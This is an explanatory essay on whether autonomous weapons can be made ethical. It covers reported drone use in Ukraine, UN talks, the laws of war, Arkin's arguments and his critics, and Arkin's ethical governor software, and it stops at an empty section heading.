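# Can autonomous weapons be made ethical, and would learning from soldiers pass on their moral failings?

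## What are autonomous weapons, and what would make one ethical?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and usually limits where and for how long it operates, but no one picks the particular vehicle, building or person it strikes. States have debated such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly about the danger of giving up the human decision to kill.

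Some engineers and lawyers argue that a good enough machine might do less wrong in war than people do, because it feels neither rage nor fear. Soldiers sometimes murder prisoners, shoot in panic or despise the people they fight among. The machine's builders could write the rules of war into its software as explicit instructions. They could also train it on records of what soldiers chose in combat, but those records would include the soldiers' faults. Whether this defeats the purpose depends on which faults they are and on what "ethical" means for a weapon.

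### The weapon and its near relatives

The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and count the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) among those who share it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly says that sensor processing, rather than human input, determines the target. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard view covers missiles that home on enemy radar, systems that shoot down incoming missiles and even landmines, since all of these strike without anyone choosing the particular target. Other definitions are far narrower. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad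 definition at least leaves open whether such a weapon can choose well, which a definition should not settle.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, watches the camera picture, picks the target and fires. Some drones add machine vision. After the operator chooses a target, the drone locks on to it and steers the last stretch by itself, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. Until recently, armies used machine vision at scale only in this way, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*.

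The best-known example of software that recommends targets to a person is Lavender, a program of the Israeli army. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *ООН предупреди за оръжия, които могат да убиват без човешка намеса*, summarises reports on it by *+972 Magazine* and *The Guardian*. According to these reports, Lavender helped the army find thousands of people in Gaza whom it linked to Hamas, and early in the campaign a person may have spent as little as twenty seconds checking a target. Israeli experts dispute this account and describe the program as an aid to analysts at an early stage of the decision. On either account a person approves the strike, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But if the reports are right, the quality of the decision depends on how much an analyst can check in as little as twenty seconds.

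Writers often classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target and firing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), a person is in the loop if the weapon cannot work without one, on the loop if they supervise and can step in, and out of the loop if the weapon selects and engages targets alone. The difference between the last two is a matter of degree. Commanders can switch off automatic sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, but no human supervisor can keep pace with them. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes, leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate.

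### Use and regulation in late 2026

Missile interceptors have been in use for decades. The present dispute is about newer weapons, mostly small drones, that use computer vision to pick out targets on the ground, and reports about them conflict. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch knew of no weapon in routine service as of August 2026 that worked fully autonomously from detection to strike. The German news agency DPA went further in November, reporting that experts see no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use at all, a claim repeated in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. But *The New York Times*, as relayed by the news site Fakti.bg, reported that both Russia and Ukraine had used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones, though most drones with AI still needed a person to confirm the target.

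The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a nineteen-year-old student and two men. Meduza reports evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and drones of this kind carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found an unencrypted minicomputer with terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. They believe that an operator sent it towards the gas station and that it then picked its target, perhaps the propane tanks, by itself.

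This is good evidence, but it comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The machine also played only a small part in choosing the target, since a person had already chosen the gas station.

A weaker, older claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human involvement in the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which draws on a *New Scientist* report, says the drones killed two soldiers and had instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

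Some of the conflict between the reports is only a difference in wording. "No routine use" and "limited use" can both be true, and a group that reports no routine use of fully autonomous weapons is apparently not counting missile interceptors, which the standard definition includes. But DPA's experts and *The New York Times* do disagree about a fact, and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage supports the newspaper's account. Most likely, AI-guided weapons that select their own ground targets exist in small, experimental numbers, while a person still chooses the target in ordinary practice.

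States are trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in two forums. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument. According to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, 163 states voted for it, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine abstained, including China. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva for their review conference. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).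 A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Vesti.bg reports that in working papers for the UN, the United States and its allies argue that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties, because machines do not feel fear, anger or fatigue and can strike more precisely than a soldier under stress. There is hardly any record of use against which to check this claim.

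### The rules of war

The law protects civilians through rules that govern each attack, so fewer civilian deaths would not by themselves show that a weapon's attacks were lawful. Three rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. If a patrol sees one man setting up a mortar and another digging a ditch for his crops, it may fire at the man with the mortar but not at the farmer, who is a civilian. A related rule protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that machines will miss the signs that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting. The reported order to destroy everything at Chasiv Yar would have left distinction to whoever decided where to send the drones.

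Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a lone sniper is on the roof of an apartment block while forty families shelter in the cellar. The sniper is a lawful target, but an army may not bring down the building to kill him. If the block housed the headquarters of a major offensive, competent lawyers might disagree about whether the attack was lawful, because the law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

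Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that planners and attackers must take to verify the target and spare civilians. For example, an officer who wants to destroy an arms workshop and knows that its cleaners go home at six must wait until they have left if the delay causes no military disadvantage.

These rules all bind people, so saying that a machine follows the laws of war means that a person could lawfully have made the same attacks.

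### How a machine learns from examples

In machine learning, engineers do not write out the rule that a program should follow. They give it examples and a procedure for finding a rule that fits them. Take a program that sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. A person goes through a crate and attaches the right answer, called a label, to each tomato, and the labelled examples together make up the training data. Let the program receive two measurements, redness and softness, each between 0 and 1, and let it begin by weighting them equally:

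score = 0.5 × redness + 0.5 × softness

A score of 1 means ripe and 0 means unripe. A red but firm tomato, with redness 0.9 and softness 0.2, scores 0.55. Its label is "ripe", so the score is too low by 0.45. The training procedure raises each weight by a tenth of this error multiplied by that weight's measurement. The weights become about 0.54 and 0.51, and the same tomato scores 0.59. After thousands of such corrections, the weights fit the labels about as well as two weights can, and the engineers test the program on tomatoes not used in training. Systems that recognise objects in pictures adjust millions of weights, but they learn from labels in the same way. Those in self-targeting drones typically train on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

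Nothing in the procedure checks whether the labels are correct. If the person with the crate thought that every yellow tomato was unripe, the program would learn to reject ripe yellow ones, and it would still score well on a test that the same person had labelled. For weapons, it matters whether a label describes an object or records a decision. Ukraine's archive of battlefield footage has labels of the first kind, such as "tank", which someone can in principle check by looking at the object. A label such as "fire" records what a person chose to do, and that choice may have been wrong.

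### Four meanings of "ethical"

People who call an autonomous weapon ethical, or deny that it could be, may have any of these claims in mind:

- The machine keeps the laws of war.
- The machine does less wrong than soldiers would in its place. This is the claim for which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin is best known.
- The machine acts for moral reasons, as a soldier does who holds fire because he pities the man in his sights.
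- People are justified in deploying the machine.

A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in one kind of mission, 5 of every 100 attacks by soldiers are wrongful, compared with 2 of every 100 by a machine. The machine sometimes breaks the laws of war but does less wrong than the soldiers. Now suppose the machine is so cheap and safe for its owners that the army makes 300 attacks instead of 100. There would then be 6 wrongful attacks instead of 5, and a general who defended the deployment by the error rate alone would be leaving out the total number of wrongful attacks, which is the figure that matters.

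A perfect legal record would not settle the comparison with soldiers either. The law generally permits killing enemy soldiers in their sleep, but some soldiers who have the chance decline. A machine that attacked every lawful target would never show that mercy. A program like the tomato sorter also has no moral reasons, however good its results, so casualty statistics will not persuade a critic who thinks that only a being with moral reasons may take a life. Much of the disagreement in Geneva is of this kind. The American working papers compare machines with stressed soldiers. A low error rate does not address the objection of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who warned ahead of the conference that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line", as WGCU reports.

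### Moral failings and innocent mistakes

The comparison with soldiers also depends on what counts as a failing. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint might shoot the driver of an approaching car, who turns out to be a civilian on his way to work.

The soldier may kill out of bad values, because he thinks the lives of local people count for little. Or he may sincerely believe that soldiers must spare civilians, but take this driver for a bomber because of the driver's ethnic group, when he would have waved through one of his own people who drove the same way. Prejudice then distorts his reading of the facts, even if his aims are decent. Or he may see that the car is probably harmless and know that he ought to wait, but fail to act on the values he holds and fire because a friend died that morning and he is furious.

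Alternatively, the soldier may have mistaken the phone in the driver's hand for a weapon because the sun was on the windscreen. If he took what care he could, this was an innocent mistake of perception, terrible for the driver but not a moral failing. If he was careless, that would show bad values if he barely looked because he did not care whom he hit, but it might not if the reason was that he had not slept for two days.

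A bare record could show only that a car approached and a soldier fired, whether the cause was glare, contempt or anger over a friend's death, but these causes need different remedies. A better camera helps with glare but not with contempt. A machine wouldn't fire to avenge a dead friend, but if its training data include shots by furious soldiers, labeled "fire", those shots count as correct answers unless someone finds and removes them.

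## Would machines fight more ethically than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons begins with the conduct of soldiers. He expects no machine to be perfectly ethical, but thinks that one which did less wrong than soldiers would save civilian lives. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, draws on a good deal of military history, but the argument reduces to three premises and a conclusion:

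1. Soldiers often commit wrongs in war, even after training in the law.
2. The causes are largely fear, anger, the wish for revenge and the need to protect themselves.
3. Engineers can build a machine that has none of these.
4. So a machine could do less wrong than soldiers do.

One of these causes is self-protection. At a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to see what is in an approaching car may die if it is a bomb, so he has a reason to fire while he is still unsure. If a machine is there alone, only the machine is at risk, so its commander can have it wait until the driver stops or the car explodes. The advantage shrinks if soldiers are standing behind the machine, or if it is so expensive that the army wants it to defend itself. Where the advantage holds, the machine can be simple, as long as it is set to require more certainty before firing than a frightened soldier safely can.

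Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, to combine information from more sources, and to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He is cautious about these engineering predictions. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) leaves open how far machines can follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. Arkin (2015) asked for a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can save civilians, and said he was not averse to a ban if they can't. He would limit the machines to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in intense wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies. They would work alongside soldiers rather than replace them.

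### The survey of American troops in Iraq

For evidence about present-day soldiers, Arkin relies mainly on a survey from the Iraq war, reported in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Behavioural health professionals went to Iraq to conduct it after the commanding general there asked for an assessment of his troops' mental health. They surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the news report *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). Three earlier teams had made similar surveys, but this was the first to include questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

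The troops said how much they agreed with various statements and whether they had done certain things themselves. Most of the figures below come from Arkin's summary, but those on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the separate figures for soldiers and Marines on treating noncombatants as insurgents come from the campaign group Human Rights First.

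| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
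| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to say so. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

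These findings all rest on what troops said about themselves, and people tend to keep quiet about things that could get them punished, so the true rate of mistreatment was probably above 10 per cent. The attitudes are harder to interpret. A Marine who did not agree that he would report a comrade may have been undecided, and one who would not promise respect to *all* noncombatants may have treated nearly all of them decently. The 10 per cent figure also counts a kick the same as a smashed door, and it does not measure unlawful killing, the wrong that a better weapon might prevent. Arkin cites an older study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer to measuring this. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. However, these figures do not separate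 witnesses from killers.

The link between anger and mistreatment is consistent with Arkin's account of the causes but doesn't prove it. Heavy combat may produce both, and some troops may have grown angrier after they began to mistreat people. Arkin also lists weak leadership, poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count as causes of war crimes, and a machine without emotions could still receive a bad order. In the survey, a third of the Marines and more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their leaders had made it clear they must not mistreat noncombatants.

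The evidence also comes from a counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which Arkin advises against using autonomous weapons. These troops were fighting insurgents among a civilian population. Soldiers would meet fewer civilians in the wars for which he recommends the weapons, so the Iraq figures are a poor guide to how much harm a machine could prevent there.

Still, one in ten is too many to blame on a few bad men, and the answers about reporting suggest that comrades would often have kept silent. The military responded with more training. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* describes a revised curriculum with more on values and battlefield ethics, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) sets out further plans for Congress. If the training works, a machine has to do better than the retrained soldiers, a higher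 standard than the troops of 2006.

### Bias, exhaustion and mistaken targets

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, doubts that training can do enough. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he extends the argument about violent emotions to the ordinary weaknesses of human perception and reasoning. He thinks critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists.

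Human Rights Watch had argued that a human soldier who came upon children playing with toy guns would recognise the game and their mother's fear, while a machine might attack. Heller changes the scenario so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and recently saw a close friend die. The fighting around him is loud and hot, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire without thinking.

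Prejudice makes such errors more likely for some victims than for others. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants briefly saw pictures of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones, and had to decide as fast as they could whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. The man's race affected how sure they had to be before shooting, but not how well they could tell a gun from a phone. Suppose that someone shoots a white man when 80 per cent sure that he is armed, but a Black man when only 60 per cent sure. If both men look 70 per cent likely to be armed, he will shoot only the Black man. In a later study, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

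Exhaustion and stress lead to bad decisions even without prejudice. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it's unclear how much of their willingness was due to tiredness. In an experiment with police officers, very anxious officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calmer ones, and shot about one in five of the suspects who were trying to surrender.

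Heller, following an account by the law professor Peter Margulies, sees two further biases in a 2015 American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which killed dozens of civilians. The military had assumed that the hospital was a Taliban base. It took the building's distinctive type of arch as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had the same type, although such arches are common in the region.

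One mistake here is base-rate bias, the habit of relying on a specific detail and ignoring how common it is. Suppose a district has 100 large buildings, 2 of which are Taliban bases. Both bases have the arch, but so do 60 of the other 98 buildings. The arch is hardly evidence, because it raises the chance that a building is a base only from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent (2 in 62).

The other mistake is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose an officer is 80 per cent sure that the building is a base, which means odds of 4 to 1. He then learns that ambulances keep arriving, and suppose this is four times as likely at a hospital as at a base. He should lower his odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent, and hold the attack until he knows more. If he explains the ambulances away, he stays at 80 per cent. According to Margulies, the military ignored extensive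 indications that the building was not a base.

A computer would do this arithmetic correctly if someone gave it the right counts of arches and ambulances. Heller's version is stronger than Arkin's because a soldier can make either mistake without being angry or afraid. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Some of these errors surely involved prejudice or carelessness, but many must have been innocent mistakes. If so, a machine might save more civilians by seeing and counting better than by being free of anger.

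Heller reports that urging people to take more care, or teaching them about their biases, does little good. In a simulated air-defence task, experienced naval officers showed the same biases as trainees. This is fairly strong evidence about errors of judgement, but training might still make a soldier less willing to kick a civilian, or more willing to report a comrade who did.

Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have or will. But nearly all of his evidence is about people. It shows that machines have a low standard to beat, but doesn't establish that they can beat it in a crowded street. Heller himself accepts that machines will sometimes struggle to tell civilians from fighters.

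### Killing without anger

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that soldiers are often confused, frightened and cruel, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was done calmly. In the Nazi camps, the SS classified prisoners by coloured triangles and destroyed them systematically. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to run the war by numbers. Commanders wanted a high body count, and soldiers came to see anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz argue that removing passion from war would leave this kind of wrongdoing in place and might encourage it, though they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

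They explain how with the help of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied what weakens people's ordinary resistance to violence. When an authority approves the killing, those who carry it out no longer feel that it is theirs to judge. Routine has a similar effect, because people who each perform one small step rarely reach a moment at which they have to ask whether the whole is right. And once they cease to see the victims as human, their moral rules no longer seem to apply. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all of this. An operator defers to a computer that he doesn't understand, engineers and officers each settle one detail of an attack that none of them carries out, and the sensors reduce a person to a pattern of data. (Whether this reduction wrongs the victim even when the target is lawful is a separate objection, about dignity.)

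The American drone programme gives them some support. Barack Obama said that its machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. But people chose the targets, so the programme is evidence about remote killing guided by data, and only indirectly about autonomy.

A defender of Arkin can reply that an army bent on murder does not need autonomous weapons, since the British used rifles. A machine with a firm rule against attacking civilians would even be a worse tool for such an army than an obedient soldier. But the people who set the army's policy also set the machine's rules. Arkin lists motives for killing civilians, including revenge, strategic usefulness and the wish to eliminate people who might one day become fighters. He says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and should stay so. Yet a commander who thinks this way can give the machine his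 conclusion as a target category, without the reasoning behind it.

Renic and Schwarz also complain that defenders of these weapons imagine an ideal machine. Real ones learn from data, need frequent updates that complicate earlier testing, and improve partly through errors that kill people. Heller makes the same complaint about ideal soldiers, and both are fair. The comparison that matters is between exhausted recruits and the machines that armies actually build, such as the drone that apparently picked its own target at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Arkin's moratorium would address this by keeping machines out of use until they had proved better than soldiers, but Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used them without waiting for that proof.

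The two sides draw opposite conclusions from research showing that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation and overlook signs that it is wrong. Renic and Schwarz fear that operators will stop judging for themselves. Heller concludes that a supervising operator is a poor safeguard, and would instead have people certify the weapon before it is used.

### Bad commanders and the soldiers who remain

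James Dawes, who has worked with war criminals, thinks that defenders of autonomous weapons misunderstand how atrocities happen (*Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, 2022). He points to decades of research which found that perpetrators were much like everyone else. Their surroundings made the difference, above all training that presented the enemy as inferior and gradual habituation to violence. Machines come out of the same surroundings, so Dawes expects them to absorb the same prejudices. His example is an Amazon hiring program that systematically devalued women applicants although it was working as intended.

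Arkin could accept most of this, since he doesn't blame a cruel minority either. A machine that didn't share a vengeful unit's culture might be just what the unit needed, but its builders would have to keep that culture out of it. A program trained on a platoon's decisions might well pick up the platoon's contempt for the enemy, whereas a rule against shooting people who surrender would not.

Dawes also warns that autonomous weapons will extend the reach of people who want to do harm, and that cheap ones will spread to armed groups. This is plausible, and it gives states a reason to hesitate before developing machines they can't keep to themselves, but it doesn't show that a well-made machine would behave worse than a soldier. His evidence from existing drones is weaker. He cites an estimate that drone strikes away from battlefields killed many civilians compared with crewed weapons on conventional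 battlefields. The settings differ as well as the weapons, so the drones may not have caused the difference.

His point about accidents is harder to answer. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small faults can cascade into disasters not caused mainly by operator error. A soldier who panics endangers the people within range of his rifle, but a software fault is present in every machine that runs the software. Once someone has noticed the fault, engineers can correct it in every machine at once, which nobody can do with soldiers' panic.

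Finally, Dawes argues that people kill more easily when they do not have to face the victim, and autonomous weapons put the victim further away than ever. Arkin agrees that distance makes killing easier, and writes of "numbed killing" by drone operators on the other side of the world. He therefore wants to build restraints into the weapon, because the operator may no longer feel any restraint. This would help only if the restraints work, and it would not make the commander who sends the weapon any less numb.

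The philosopher Ryan Tonkens makes a simpler objection, that people would stay on the battlefield and could still commit crimes there. Arkin's own plan has machines fighting alongside soldiers. Take again the invented rates of 5 wrongful attacks in every 100 by soldiers and 2 in every 100 by machines. If soldiers make 60 of the next 100 attacks and machines make 40, there will be about 3.8 wrongful attacks (3 by soldiers and 0.8 by machines), instead of the 5 expected if soldiers made them all. The machines' rate is less than half the soldiers' rate, but the total falls by only about a quarter. The machines would also do nothing directly about the kicks and smashed property in the Iraq survey, since troops did these things with their hands and feet.

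Arkin replies that a machine in the unit could record what everyone does and report violations, and that its presence might deter them. This could be a real benefit, given how many troops in Iraq would not promise to report a comrade, but an unarmed camera could provide it too. Arkin himself mentions another approach, software that would advise human soldiers on ethical decisions. A fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a soldier who has better sensors, a camera watching him and this kind of software.

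Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger without autonomy, but its operators can still misjudge a target. In 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to the general who investigated, the military expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model, and the drone's operators ignored signs that this was the wrong car. If removing the person from the decision has a separate advantage, it is probably in cases like this one, where the operator is safe but still sees what he expects to see.

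### Mercy, refusal and holding fire

Soldiers also sometimes behave better than their orders or the law require. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers noticed a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to scare him away, whereas a machine without mercy would have killed him. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* includes this among its cases of the "naked soldier", an enemy whom soldiers are reluctant to shoot because for the moment he looks like any other man.

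Heller replies that the law did not require the soldiers to spare the man, and that most modern killing happens too far away for anyone to see what state the victim is in. Heller also argues that mercy can endanger others. The soldiers' sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were, and the man might have gone on to kill prisoners. These replies show that sparing an enemy is sometimes a mistake, but not that an army loses nothing if it can never spare one. Anyone who thinks a decent soldier may owe his enemy more than the law requires has to count that loss, though someone who judges weapons by civilian deaths alone can ignore it.

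The ability to refuse an unlawful order matters more for civilians. A soldier whose commander tells him to fire on a village can refuse, and critics doubt that a machine could. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it has identified as civilian, whatever its operator orders. Arkin's proposed ethical governor is a component of this kind. Heller adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, citing twenty places where, according to the Early Warning Project, more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed.

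Those numbers are grim, but they include only the orders that someone obeyed. When soldiers refuse and nobody dies, the refusal doesn't appear in any death toll, so no one knows how obedience and refusal compare. The programmed refusal also depends on how the machine classifies people. If a commander has the villagers entered as fighters, the refusal won't trigger, whereas a soldier can see that they are children. The governments and militias behind such massacres are also the least likely to install the rule or leave it switched on.

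Some soldiers may not shoot even when they should. The American military writer S.L.A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that only 15 per cent of the men interviewed about an engagement had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Arkin repeats this as fact and suggests that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". Later historians have questioned whether Marshall collected data that could support the claim. If Marshall was right, his finding is a problem for Arkin, because a machine that fired whenever the law allowed would kill many people whom human riflemen would have left alive.

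Heller relies instead on a figure from Vietnam, that 90 per cent of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, and infers that nearly 90 per cent will kill when they are legally entitled to. That doesn't follow, because a soldier can aim to miss, or fire in one fight and spare a man in the next. Neither figure measures how often soldiers hold fire out of mercy, which we would need to know to say how much difference a machine without mercy would make.

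### Where would the machine's standards come from?

Arkin's argument establishes that a machine could do less wrong than soldiers, since their record leaves plenty of room for improvement and none of the objections proves that a machine could not do better. But a machine can lack fear and anger and still lack good standards. A landmine has neither emotion, and it kills the child who steps on it. To do better than a soldier, a machine needs a way to tell a farmer from a man with a mortar, and a level of certainty below which it holds fire.

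Both have to come from people, either those who wrote the laws of war or the soldiers whose decisions the machine learned from.

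## Can the rules of war be programmed?

The best-known attempt to program the laws of war into a machine is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that blocks any attack that violates its coded rules. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it with funding from the US Army Research Office, and in 2009 they described a prototype that restrained a simulated drone. They named it after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the machinery that would carry it out. It can only stop or modify a proposed attack and does not look for targets itself.

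### How the governor works

The governor has two stores of rules. One contains the laws of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The other contains the rules of engagement for the current mission, which are the army's orders about when its forces may or must fire. Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the machine has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Each rule comes with an explanation in ordinary English, so an operator can read why it applied.

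When the other software proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns the sensor data and the map into a list of statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks that the machine is sure enough of what the target is. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if even one applies.
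4. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them requires it.
5. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that would do less harm to civilians and buildings. If it finds no option whose harm is acceptable given the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.
6. If it has blocked the attack, it reports the rule responsible, so that the planning software or the operator can try something else.

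In simplified notation, let *a* be the proposed attack, *a\** the version of it that the search in step 5 selects, and ∅ no attack at all. The governor *G* is then a function:

G(a) = a\*, if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and h(a\*) ≤ L(n)

G(a) = ∅, otherwise

Here *h* is the expected harm, *n* is the importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5, and *L(n)* is the most harm the code allows for a target of that importance. The robot should never carry out an action in *U*, the set of unethical lethal actions. The governor ensures this by turning every member of *U* into ∅, provided the code describes *U* correctly.

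Step 4 makes the governor stricter than the law. The governor would block even a lawful attack on sleeping enemies unless the mission's orders required it. But if the orders do require it, an attack that the law only permits becomes a duty.

### A funeral and a convoy

In one test, the simulated drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The team had set the rest of the software to attack any enemy it identified, so that software proposes an attack. The governor's list of statements describes the target as an identified group of soldiers, inside the mission area and near a cultural landmark. The statement about the landmark triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and the drone continues its mission.

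Most people would welcome this result, but the rule behind it protects the cemetery, not the mourners. It would not have applied if the soldiers had buried their friend beside a road.

In the second, harder test, an enemy convoy is standing between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the orders require attacking enemy convoys, so the governor searches for a position from which the drone could release its weapon without damaging the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one, though the people in the taxi might die. The code allows a low level of civilian harm for a target of this importance and classifies the harm to the taxi's occupants as low, so the governor permits the attack.

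The search starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the harm is still above the limit. Once it finds an acceptable way to drop a bomb, it stops without checking whether one of the drone's smaller missiles would have spared the taxi. This is a flaw, because the law on precautions requires attackers to consider less harmful means. The bomb may still have been the right choice, since in the team's invented figures it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with only 20 per cent for a missile. An advantage of written rules is that anyone who reads the procedure can see the flaw and correct it.

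### "Guilt" and responsibility

The governor relies on predictions of harm, which can be wrong, so Arkin added a function that he calls guilt. After an attack, the machine compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted, and if the damage is worse, its guilt score goes up. As the score passes each of several thresholds, the machine loses the use of more of its weapons, until it can't attack at all. The score can't fall during the mission.

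In a simplified version, the machine adds up the unexpected civilian deaths and stops attacking when the total reaches 5. If it predicts one death in its first attack and counts four, it adds 3 to the total. If it predicts none in the second and counts two, the total reaches 5 and it stops. This works like a circuit breaker and doesn't resemble remorse. The rule is sensible because repeated surprises suggest that the estimates are wrong. But it takes effect only after people have died, and it won't take effect at all if the sensors misidentify dead civilians as fighters.

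The machine may attack only while someone has accepted responsibility for the mission. Another component, the responsibility advisor, shows that person what they are accepting and why the governor has blocked an attack. The operator can override the governor, but has to do so knowingly. The philosopher Don Howard (2023), in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, thinks this design would have prevented the American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. He says a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on the hospital by itself, and would have warned an operator who overrode it that he might be about to commit a war crime.

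### What the governor has to be told

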